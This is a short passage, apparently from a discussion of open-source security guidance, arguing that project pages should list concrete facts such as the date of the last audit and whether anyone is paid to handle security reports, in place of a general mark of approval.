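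If the guidance demands little, deployers may mistake a project that meets it for a secure one. The project's page should therefore describe the security work people have done, including the date of the last audit and whether anyone is paid to handle reports, instead of giving a general mark of approval. Companies that need more security work can pay for it or do it themselves. If nobody has time to handle security reports, a maintainer can say so in one sentence on the page.
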